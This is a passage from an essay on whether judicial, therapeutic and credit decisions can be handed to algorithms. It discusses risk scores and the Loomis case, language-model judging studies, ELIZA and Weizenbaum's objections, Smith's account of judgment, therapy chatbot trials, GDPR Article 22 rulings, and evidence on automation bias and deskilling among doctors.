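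The calculation also assumes that the judge estimates risk as the program does. A judge who detains a man with a 15 per cent risk may think offences very harmful, may have overestimated the risk, or may have seen something that is not in the file. The New York judges had no clear risk threshold from which to calculate a ratio. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the economist Ashesh Rambachan, using the same data, estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. A program that inferred those judges' values from their decisions would also learn their mistakes.

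Even when Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' decisions instead of defendants' behaviour, following the model would have reduced crime more than the judges did. A likely reason is that the model learned what judges usually do and left out their day-to-day inconsistencies. Rambachan found clear gains only from replacing decisions where judges make systematic mistakes. When the program replaced every decision, the result depended on how one weighs crime against detention, which is a value judgement.

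Courts have good reasons to be cautious about using weights from past decisions. In Virginia, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that when judges departed from a score's recommendation, Black offenders tended to get longer sentences. Training a program on those decisions would build this pattern into its weights as if it reflected the judges' considered view of what matters. Past decisions were also made under past law, and old files would not reflect a change in public opinion about jailing people for missed court dates.

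A better way to set the weights is for people to argue about them openly. Virginia's legislature introduced its score to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that if judges had always followed it, sentences would have been shorter and fewer offenders would have been imprisoned, with slightly more reoffending, which is roughly the trade the legislature wanted. People would still be making the decision, but in advance and for everyone at once. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum opposed automated judges however well they performed.

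A general rule handles variation in D, the harm of detention, badly. After a week in jail, one defendant may have lost only the week, while another has also lost her job and her flat. These are broken-leg cases in which the unusual fact changes the stakes rather than the predicted risk. Research on overrides measures only judges' predictions, so it does not show how well judges spot such cases.

### What a court may do with a score

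The best-known American ruling on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge had a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program, which rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

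Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret. He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the program should not have taken his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could check the facts that went into the score, that the judge had other reasons for the sentence, and that using sex made the score more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that scores which ignore sex can overstate the risk that women will reoffend.

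But the court limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may consider a score when deciding, for example, whether an offender can live safely under supervision outside prison, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must also include a warning to judges that the method is secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.

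The permitted use of the score is hard to tell apart from the forbidden one, because a judge who concludes from the score that an offender cannot live safely outside prison will probably send the offender to prison. The requirement of independent reasons is the more useful safeguard. An appeal court can check whether those reasons stand up without the score, although it cannot check whether the judge would have thought of them without it. Under European law, the question is instead whether the decision was automated.

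COMPAS is opaque mostly because its formula is a trade secret, not because it has too many steps for anyone to follow, which is what Humphreys calls epistemic opacity. *Psychological AI* describes COMPAS as using more than 130 undisclosed variables, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. If the company published the weights, which a court or legislature could require, a clerk could probably work out a score by hand.

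Such scores are also not very accurate. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffended above a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six scores used before trial had AUCs between 64 and 73 per cent. One experiment found that untrained people, paid to read short descriptions of defendants, predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants did not learn after each answer whether they had been right, and judges rarely learn this either.

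### A language model hears an appeal

Unlike COMPAS, which gives a judge a number, a language model can read the arguments and write the ruling. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal over international war crimes that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal's four versions combined a sympathetic or unsympathetic portrayal of the defendant with a lower-court decision that either agreed or conflicted with precedent (earlier rulings on the same point).

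Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment responded similarly. The portrayal did influence the judges, but precedent did not. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked. They called it "a formalist judge, not a human judge", where "formalist" means deciding by the legal rules alone.

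A Washington Post commentary, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, remarks that the result shows either how fallible human judges are or how wise. If the defendant's character has no bearing on the legal question, the model followed the law and the judges did not. But judges with long experience may have learned when applying a rule strictly produces a bad result, which students have had less chance to learn. The experiment cannot show which reading is correct, because nobody knows the right answer to the appeal. It also used one case, with only about eight judges for each version, and a model from 2024.

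The experiment did not test the kind of judgement that matters most in hard cases. Precedent pointed one way or the other in every version, so a good rule-follower always had a rule to follow. An appeal judge also has to decide what to do when precedents conflict or do not reach the case at all. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that AI should support human judges instead of trying to reproduce everything they do. Posner has since argued in a lecture that language models are unlikely to replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

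*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) is more favourable to machines. It compares sentences from several language models with sentences from judges, using the judges' average as the standard because nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The study concludes that language models, with suitable prompts, can sentence more accurately than people.

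A program that gives exactly the average of the judges' sentences will be no further from the right sentence, whatever that is, than the judges are on average. Suppose three judges give 2, 4 and 9 years for the same crime, so the program gives 5. If the right sentence is 2 years, the program is off by 3, and the judges are off by 0, 2 and 7, which also averages 3. If the right sentence is 4, the program is off by 1 and the judges by more than 2 on average. A program that is only near the average can do worse than the judges. If it gives 6 years and the right sentence is 2, it is off by 4.

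All of this assumes that the judges are aiming for the same sentence and missing it by different amounts. Some of them surely are, and averaging works well for correcting their errors. But a judge who sets C at 10 and a judge who sets it at 5 want different things from a sentence. A model whose output falls between theirs in effect sets a value for C that no judge has to justify.

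## ELIZA and automated therapy: the argument that some judgements should stay human

Joseph Weizenbaum accepted that computers might decide court cases correctly, but he still thought nobody should let them. He came to this view after building ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. The program held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. It followed a few simple rules, but some users confided in it, and a group led by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wanted to treat patients by computer.

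### How ELIZA replied

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explains how the program turned a person's sentence into a reply. Its script was a list of keywords, each with patterns for splitting a sentence such as "Well, it seems that you hate me" and templates for putting the pieces back together.

| Step | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds no keyword before the comma, so drops that part | it seems that you hate me |
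| 2 | Finds the keyword "you" and looks up its patterns | A short list of patterns to try |
| 3 | Applies the pattern "any words, YOU, any words, ME" | it seems that / you / hate / me |
| 4 | Puts the third piece into the template "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I … YOU" | WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU |

ELIZA does this without using the meaning of "hate". If the person types "it seems that you blorp me", ELIZA replies "what makes you think I blorp you". Turing's clerk could produce that reply without knowing any English, and ELIZA ran equally well on scripts in Welsh and German.

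ELIZA also ranked its keywords. In "I think everybody laughs at me", it found "I" first but switched to "everybody", which ranked higher. Weizenbaum had noticed that people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind, so the program replied, "Who in particular are you thinking of".

When a message contained no keyword, ELIZA printed a noncommittal remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. This reply looks like the most perceptive one in the conversation, but the program produced it because "Bullies" contained no keyword.

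Weizenbaum chose a therapist as ELIZA's role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes entirely from the patient. He expected his explanation of the program to dispel the illusion, and that readers would think, "I could have written that".

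### Several hundred patients an hour

Some people remained captivated by ELIZA even after hearing how it worked. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* retells the best-known story, in which Weizenbaum's secretary, who had seen him build the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could use it alone. According to Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, some people sat at the terminal for hours, and others would not let Weizenbaum record what they typed. In a passage quoted in Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), Weizenbaum later wrote that a short time with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

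These anecdotes don't show how common such reactions were, nor do they necessarily show that users believed ELIZA understood them. ELIZA printed its conversations on paper, which, as Berry notes, may have made a session feel more like writing a diary. Someone who wanted to be alone with the program may only have wanted to keep her boss from reading what she wrote.

*A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) proposed using computers to treat patients. EMHIC Global quotes the paper's estimate that "several hundred patients an hour" could use such a system, and its assurance that the system would not replace the human therapist, who would help to design and run it. Colby also thought that mental hospitals that herded thousands of patients together had already dehumanised them, and that computers offered a chance to undo some of this.

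Under Colby's proposal, therapists would have kept their jobs but no longer judged each patient's case themselves. With 300 patients an hour, a therapist checking every conversation would have twelve seconds for each. The therapist would be like the supermarket owner who can switch off the ordering program but never sees a night's order before the bakery fills it.

### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum's book setting out his objections, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), distinguishes deciding from choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes deciding as a computation that somebody can in principle program, and choosing as the product of judgement, which takes in non-mathematical things such as emotions. ELIZA decided, in this sense, to answer "everybody" before "I", but Weizenbaum chose the ranking because he knew something about how people talk when they are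 upset.

The book is long and digressive, and its argument is easier to assess in the outline that the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan gave in a review. In the words of Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, slightly shortened, it runs:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that language cannot describe.
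3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of, and empathy for, human problems.

Buchanan doubts the first step, because people are sometimes better off when others treat them as anonymous, as in voting. A defendant who makes a bad impression has a similar reason to want a court that looks only at the law. Weizenbaum agreed that a surgeon could not cut into living flesh without some psychological distance, but he thought the surgeon should remember that the patient is a whole person. He also thought that nobody should encourage patients to see themselves as objects.

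Weizenbaum denied that he had set a limit on what machines could ever do, although the second step of the argument sounds like one. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) points to a sentence in his book where he wrote that he saw no way to limit the intelligence a computer could reach. He claimed that computers learn from a different kind of life than people do, so their intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs.

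Weizenbaum states his position most clearly in a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*. He wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes get them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He added that since nobody then knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

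These two sentences support different rules. The rule about wisdom would lapse if somebody built a wise computer, so anyone who defends it alone has to keep checking what machines can do. The rule about unacceptable bases would hold however good the computer's decisions were, but a person defending it has to explain what is wrong with a correct decision reached in an alien way.

Part of Weizenbaum's explanation concerned responsibility. In 1972 he had written that once no human is responsible for what a machine says, nobody has any basis for challenging it. This argument is strong in a courtroom, because an offender facing prison is entitled to reasons he can dispute. That is why the Wisconsin Supreme Court required judges to give reasons that do not depend on the COMPAS score. The argument is weaker for therapy, because a patient who dislikes a program's reply can stop using it.

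Buchanan thought Weizenbaum's book only hinted at a workable rule, that a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. He added that a program becomes less dangerous if people can question it about its assumptions and methods. ELIZA easily meets this standard because anyone can read its script. A language model can generate long answers to such questions, but they may not describe how it arrived at its original answer.

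### What do judges know?

Weizenbaum reported in his book that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". McCarthy stood by this in his review of the book, but clarified that he meant what people could eventually tell a computer, and especially things that one person can reliably teach another.

The second qualification concedes a lot. About one in ten of the bail judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study overruled the program successfully, and it is far from clear that they could teach their colleagues to do the same. But both men were arguing about what people can tell a computer, and programs that learn have made that less important. Nobody told AlphaZero, for example, how much an active chess piece is worth. A program might learn some of what a good judge knows from examples, if somebody could say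 which decisions were good.

Weizenbaum's deeper objection was that a computer has not lived a human life. McCarthy replied that people who are both deaf and blind have very different experience from most people, yet develop surprisingly similar views of the world. This is a good answer to the claim that different experience always prevents understanding, but it does not settle the matter for machines, because a deaf and blind person still has a body, was once a child and will die. The New Republic describes a 2008 panel in Davos where Weizenbaum made this point about an artificial companion: "She was never a child." Language models weaken his case somewhat, since they learn about human lives, though only from what people have written.

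Weizenbaum had called the idea of a computer as judge or therapist an obscenity. McCarthy thought that work on a computer therapist was premature, but in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) he asked why it would be immoral to try, if researchers took the usual medical precautions in testing the treatment's effectiveness and side effects. He also asked how a graduate student in AI could be sure of not committing an obscenity.

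Weizenbaum had already compared computer therapy with prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the brain. In his response to McCarthy's review, he wrote that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and that the question is what the patient loses. McCarthy replied that he would not call lobotomy a cure if it destroys essential parts of the personality. They disagreed about the word, but both thought that a treatment could remove the symptoms and still do unacceptable harm. McCarthy regarded such harm as a side effect that doctors can look for.

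Weizenbaum thought that computer therapy would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. Doctors could look for this harm in a trial by asking the patients. He also thought such therapy would change how people in general think of human beings, and that this would do unacceptable harm to the whole culture. A trial that compares patients could not detect that harm, because it would also reach people who had never used the program, including those in the control group. McCarthy's side can fairly reply that a harm nobody knows how to measure is a weak reason for refusing treatment to a particular sick person.

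### Smith on reckoning and judgment

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith tried to say more exactly what computers lack. He calls what they do reckoning. A reckoning system handles representations that people can interpret as about the world, but it does not understand what they are about. Smith defines judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to the situation.

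Smith requires much more of judgement than the economists do, since they require only a value for each outcome. A judge who wrote down the harm of an offence and the harm of detention, without caring what happened to anyone, would meet the economists' requirement but would not have judged at all by Smith's standard.

A system capable of judgement must know the difference between how things appear and how they are. When its representation does not match the world, it must correct the representation to fit the world. It must also care about getting this right, which means something has to be at stake for it.

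Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes Smith's example of a USB stick. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the stick in slot A, but just before it does, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick, which would annoy a person who wanted her own. Smith argues that the computer could not have grasped that anything was wrong, because it cannot distinguish that particular stick from whatever fits the description "the stick in the drive".

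Smith considered deep learning, the method behind neural networks such as AlphaZero and today's language models, a real advance, but he did not think it would close this gap. Earlier AI applied logic to a world that programmers had already divided into neat objects, but the world has no such neat divisions. The number of islands in a group, for instance, depends on how small an outcrop one counts. Deep learning starts below the level of such concepts and finds weak patterns among huge numbers of variables. But Smith thought that nothing was at stake for a deep learning system, or for any successor that anyone had proposed. Schrier explains in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* that Smith did not see this barrier as a shortage of computing power, so larger machines would not remove it.

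Critics object that this standard is idealised. Smith admitted that people often fall short of it, and if they do, their capacity for judgment alone is a poor reason to keep a person in charge. We would also need to know how often people exercise that capacity, and whether their failures do more harm than a machine's. The research on bail judges' overrides is discouraging here.

The standard is also of little help in deciding where to use AI. Smith was afraid that people would give reckoning systems tasks that need judgment, but he did not say how to tell which tasks those are. Much of what people do at work is already reckoning. Someone who believes that the right action is whichever has the best consequences may see only a difficult calculation where Smith sees a need for commitment. One could say that political decisions need judgment and technical ones do not. For bail, people would then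 set the acceptable level of risk and a program would make the prediction, but choosing what to predict is both a political and a technical decision.

Keer admires the book but finds it hard to tell when Smith is describing a specific mechanism and when he is offering a broad vision. For Smith, judgment includes the ability to tell a USB stick from its description, as well as wisdom, prudence and "even virtue". That range makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against Smith.

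### Smith's predictions in 2026

The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, a friend of Smith's for more than thirty years, thinks his verdict still holds. Her *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* lists what AI systems have done since 2019, including gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code, predictions of protein structure and fluent conversation. She counts all of it as reckoning. These achievements fit one part of Smith's forecast, that reckoning would become powerful enough to transform human life.

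The list also shows how hard it is for any achievement to count against his view. People once saw feats of mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but stopped when machines took over arithmetic. If every new ability counts as reckoning as soon as a machine has it, the claim that AI will not reach judgment is no longer a prediction about what machines will be able to do.

Some parts of Smith's account can be tested. Anyone could try the USB stick trick on a present-day AI agent (a language model that can operate a computer) and see whether it notices the swap without being told to check. An agent that writes a program, runs it, sees it fail and rewrites it also gives way to the world, at least in its behaviour. Mitchell says that AI cannot yet reliably handle "everything else", meaning situations outside what it was trained on. That can be tested too, though the answer can change within months.

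Her view that no approach has begun to address how to develop judgment is harder to accept. AI companies now train language models to weigh harms, turn down some requests and admit uncertainty. This training may produce only an imitation of judgment, but it attempts part of what Smith described.

No such test can show whether anything matters to the system, because a language model might write that it cares about a patient whether or not it does. Mitchell says that, in her view, chatbots have no self for which anything could be at stake.

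Evidence can bear on Smith's two fears because they were about people. The first was that people would rely on reckoning where they need judgment. A lawyer who commented on Mitchell's post reports seeing this in legal practice, and mentions invented case references that attorneys do not bother to check. But looking up a case is among the most mechanical tasks in legal work, so this example shows carelessness more than a missing capacity for judgment. Smith's second fear was that reckoning would impress people so much that they would come to expect less than judgment from one another. Finding out whether this is happening would take many years of surveys, and any such trend may well have started before AI.

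### Trials of therapy chatbots

Researchers have tested ELIZA's successors on patients, though nobody tested ELIZA itself that way. In 2025 a team at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot based on a language model. The team recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. It gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

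After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among depressed people who used Therabot, and by 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. The difference of 3.5 points is the better measure of Therabot's effect. News reports instead cited a 51 per cent fall in depressive symptoms, which includes improvement that would have happened anyway. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot.

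The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, not with a human therapist. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from having something to talk to. A trial with ELIZA as the control would show how much the language model adds.

Other chatbots have done harm. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa after users reported that it had given them advice on losing weight, which is dangerous for people with eating disorders. But McCarthy's medical precautions are meant to catch this kind of failure, and people can object to it without relying on Weizenbaum's argument.

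Therabot's results are evidence against the claim that a machine cannot help a patient, but Weizenbaum's argument did not depend on that claim. His position allowed for machines that relieve symptoms, just as it allowed for computers that reach the correct verdict.

The trial also bears on Weizenbaum's fear that patients would come to see themselves as objects. Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist, which people who felt like objects would be unlikely to do. Weizenbaum could answer that feeling understood by a program that understands nothing is the delusion he had seen in ELIZA's users. But if he treats a bad relationship with the program as evidence of harm and a good one as evidence of delusion, nothing patients report could count against him. A fairer test would follow patients for several years to see whether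 they turn to other people less or think of themselves differently.

Weizenbaum was also comparing the program with a therapist, whereas the people on Dartmouth's waiting list were going without treatment. Colby had such patients in mind in 1966. For them, Weizenbaum's argument holds only if treatment by a machine is worse than no treatment. Lobotomy is a poor guide to that, because it is permanent, while a patient can stop using a chatbot after a week.

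Staff monitored Therabot's conversations and stepped in when a user seemed to be in danger or Therabot had given a bad answer, a protection that Colby's plan could hardly have provided. The good results were therefore achieved with people still watching over individual patients. A service with several hundred patients an hour would need a large staff to do the same, or each patient would again get only twelve seconds of a person's attention.

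## Credit scoring in Europe: when a calculation counts as a decision

Weizenbaum wanted people to keep certain decisions from computers, however well the computers performed. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), contains a narrower rule of this kind. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

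Article 22 depends on whether there was a decision and whether a person took part in it, not on how accurate the program is. A company can therefore argue in two ways that it falls outside the rule. It can say that its program only calculates and somebody else decides, or it can place an employee between the program's output and the final decision.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a German company that provides lenders with credit scores. A score is the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. To calculate it, SCHUFA places the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group has.

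A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the facts it had used and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

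OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it could. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the Court had never interpreted Article 22 until then.

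The Court found that SCHUFA's scoring met all three conditions in the article:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and adds that a decision "may include a measure". The Court held that this was broad enough to cover the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated.
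3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that when someone applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

Producing a score is therefore already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Because the Court treated the score as the decision, it did not have to ask what the bank's employees did afterwards, even if one of them read the file and signed the refusal.

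The Court had a practical reason for this reading. If only the bank counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, because that duty falls on whoever makes the automated decision. The bank might have to explain, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA arrives at a score, so nobody would have been both obliged and able to give OQ the explanation she had a right to.

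### Does a calculation decide anything?

SCHUFA accurately described its work as calculating a probability, which Turing's clerk could have done with the same data and weights. The Court rejected only SCHUFA's conclusion that a company that calculates can't also be making a decision.

The ruling doesn't turn every calculation into a decision. Suppose two banks buy the same scores. The first refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores and 5 of every 100 with high ones. The second interviews everybody and refuses 55 of every 100 with low scores and 40 of every 100 with high ones. SCHUFA does the same arithmetic for both, but only the first bank clearly draws strongly on the result. The two supermarkets with the same bread forecast differed in the same way. The Court in effect asked who decides rather than what kind of process the machine runs.

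This is awkward for SCHUFA, because its legal duties now depend partly on how its customers use its scores. The refusal figures are also weaker evidence of reliance on the score than they seem. If the scores are good, bank staff who ignored them and studied every file might still refuse nearly everyone with a low score, because their judgement would usually agree with the formula. To know how strongly the bank relies on the score, one would have to know what its staff would have decided without it.

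The ruling did not end credit scoring, since a national law can authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. According to the National Law Review, the CJEU left the next step to the court in Wiesbaden. That court had already expressed serious doubts about the German law, which regulates how lenders use scores but not how agencies produce them.

### What a company has to explain

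In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached this result, the firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score, which showed very good credit standing.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain the assessment that had lost her the contract, including why it differed from the score she had received. The explanation had to be short and clear enough to help her contest the result, so neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The firm could not use the complexity of its method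 as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

Suppose an applicant has 54 points and needs 60. Each year at the same address adds 2 points, and an unpaid bill subtracts 8. The company could tell her that she would have passed with three more years at her address, or without the unpaid bill. If the bill belongs to someone else with the same name, she would know to challenge it.

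A company can give this kind of explanation even for a neural network that nobody can interpret, because it only has to change one input and run the program again. Epistemic opacity is therefore less of an obstacle to contesting a decision than it first appears. However, the applicant learns only that three more years at her address would have helped, not why a person who moves house often should find it harder to get a phone. A complex program may also have hundreds of inputs, and the company chooses which changes to mention.

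Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy protected its method. The Court ruled that a company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Austria could not keep a law that generally put trade secrets first. By contrast, Eric Loomis's sentence stood even though the judge had seen a score calculated by a secret method.

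### Adding a person

The other way to avoid Article 22 is to involve an employee, so that the decision no longer rests "solely" on the machine. In *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, LOTI and Shoosmiths point out that human review helps determine whether the special rules apply and is also a duty under data protection law. A company therefore has an incentive to describe any signature as a review. LOTI and Shoosmiths think a token check is not enough, and that a competent person has to examine the case properly and in good time.

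Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has written part of this into law. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The Act also lets a minister declare that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

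The Act defines automated decisions more carefully than before, but it also permits more of them. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change, in force since 5 February 2026, as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A company must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that people would lose their right not to be subject to such decisions, except where sensitive data is involved. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the British regulator published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026.

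Nominal review therefore does a different kind of harm in Britain. The company could often have automated the decision legally, but if it passes off a signature as meaningful human involvement, the applicant loses the safeguards for automated decisions.

The EU may loosen its rules too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a package of changes to cut the cost of complying with digital laws. The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. It also wanted to let them rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

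On 21 October, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on the package in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that final talks could start only once the European Parliament had agreed on its own position. The current Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply until the institutions agree on a text.

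### Do reviewers notice when the machine is wrong?

The law treats a human reviewer as a safeguard, which makes sense only if reviewers catch mistakes. In an experiment published in the journal Radiology in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers gave correct suggestions for the first ten images and wrong ones for 12 of the next 40.

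| Radiologists | Correct answers when the suggestion was right | Correct answers when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. If the radiologists had ignored the suggestions, and the two sets of images were equally difficult, the columns would be about the same. The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital whose system rarely made mistakes could hardly have told its best reviewers from its worst from their results.

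The radiologists might have taken more care in a hospital, since no patient's treatment depended on their answers in the experiment. But the system was wrong on 12 of 40 images, which made them more likely than real reviewers to become suspicious of it. People also don't always follow a machine's advice, since the Wisconsin judges often departed from the recommendations they saw.

### Doctors working without the AI

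A reviewer might also lose the skill the review requires. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

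Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that adopted such a system at the end of 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same 19 doctors kept working both with and without it. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared only examinations without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) in the three months before the clinics adopted the system, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months after. Given the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

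Nobody assigned doctors at random to use AI or work without it, so other changes may have contributed to the fall in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, among other things, and the fall remained. But detection rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had started highest, which tends to happen by chance alone.

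The results with AI switched on are another reason for caution. An earlier randomised trial found that the same system raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the Polish doctors from 28.4 per cent to about 34. They reached only 25.3 per cent with its help. If AI had damaged only their unaided performance, they should have done better than that with it on. Either the doctors had become less attentive even when the AI was on, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

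Budzyń and colleagues use the same figures to question the gains in detection reported in many trials of AI. Doctors in these trials find more adenomas with AI than without it, but if doctors who use AI on some days do worse on the others, part of that gain comes from a decline in the comparison group.

No one has repeated the Polish study exactly. The closest attempt is a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

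| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI. After the researchers took it away, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, adjusting for differences between patients. So the doctors had apparently neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the AI.

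This contradicts the Polish result less directly than it seems to. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. Their trial could also have missed a real decline, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent.

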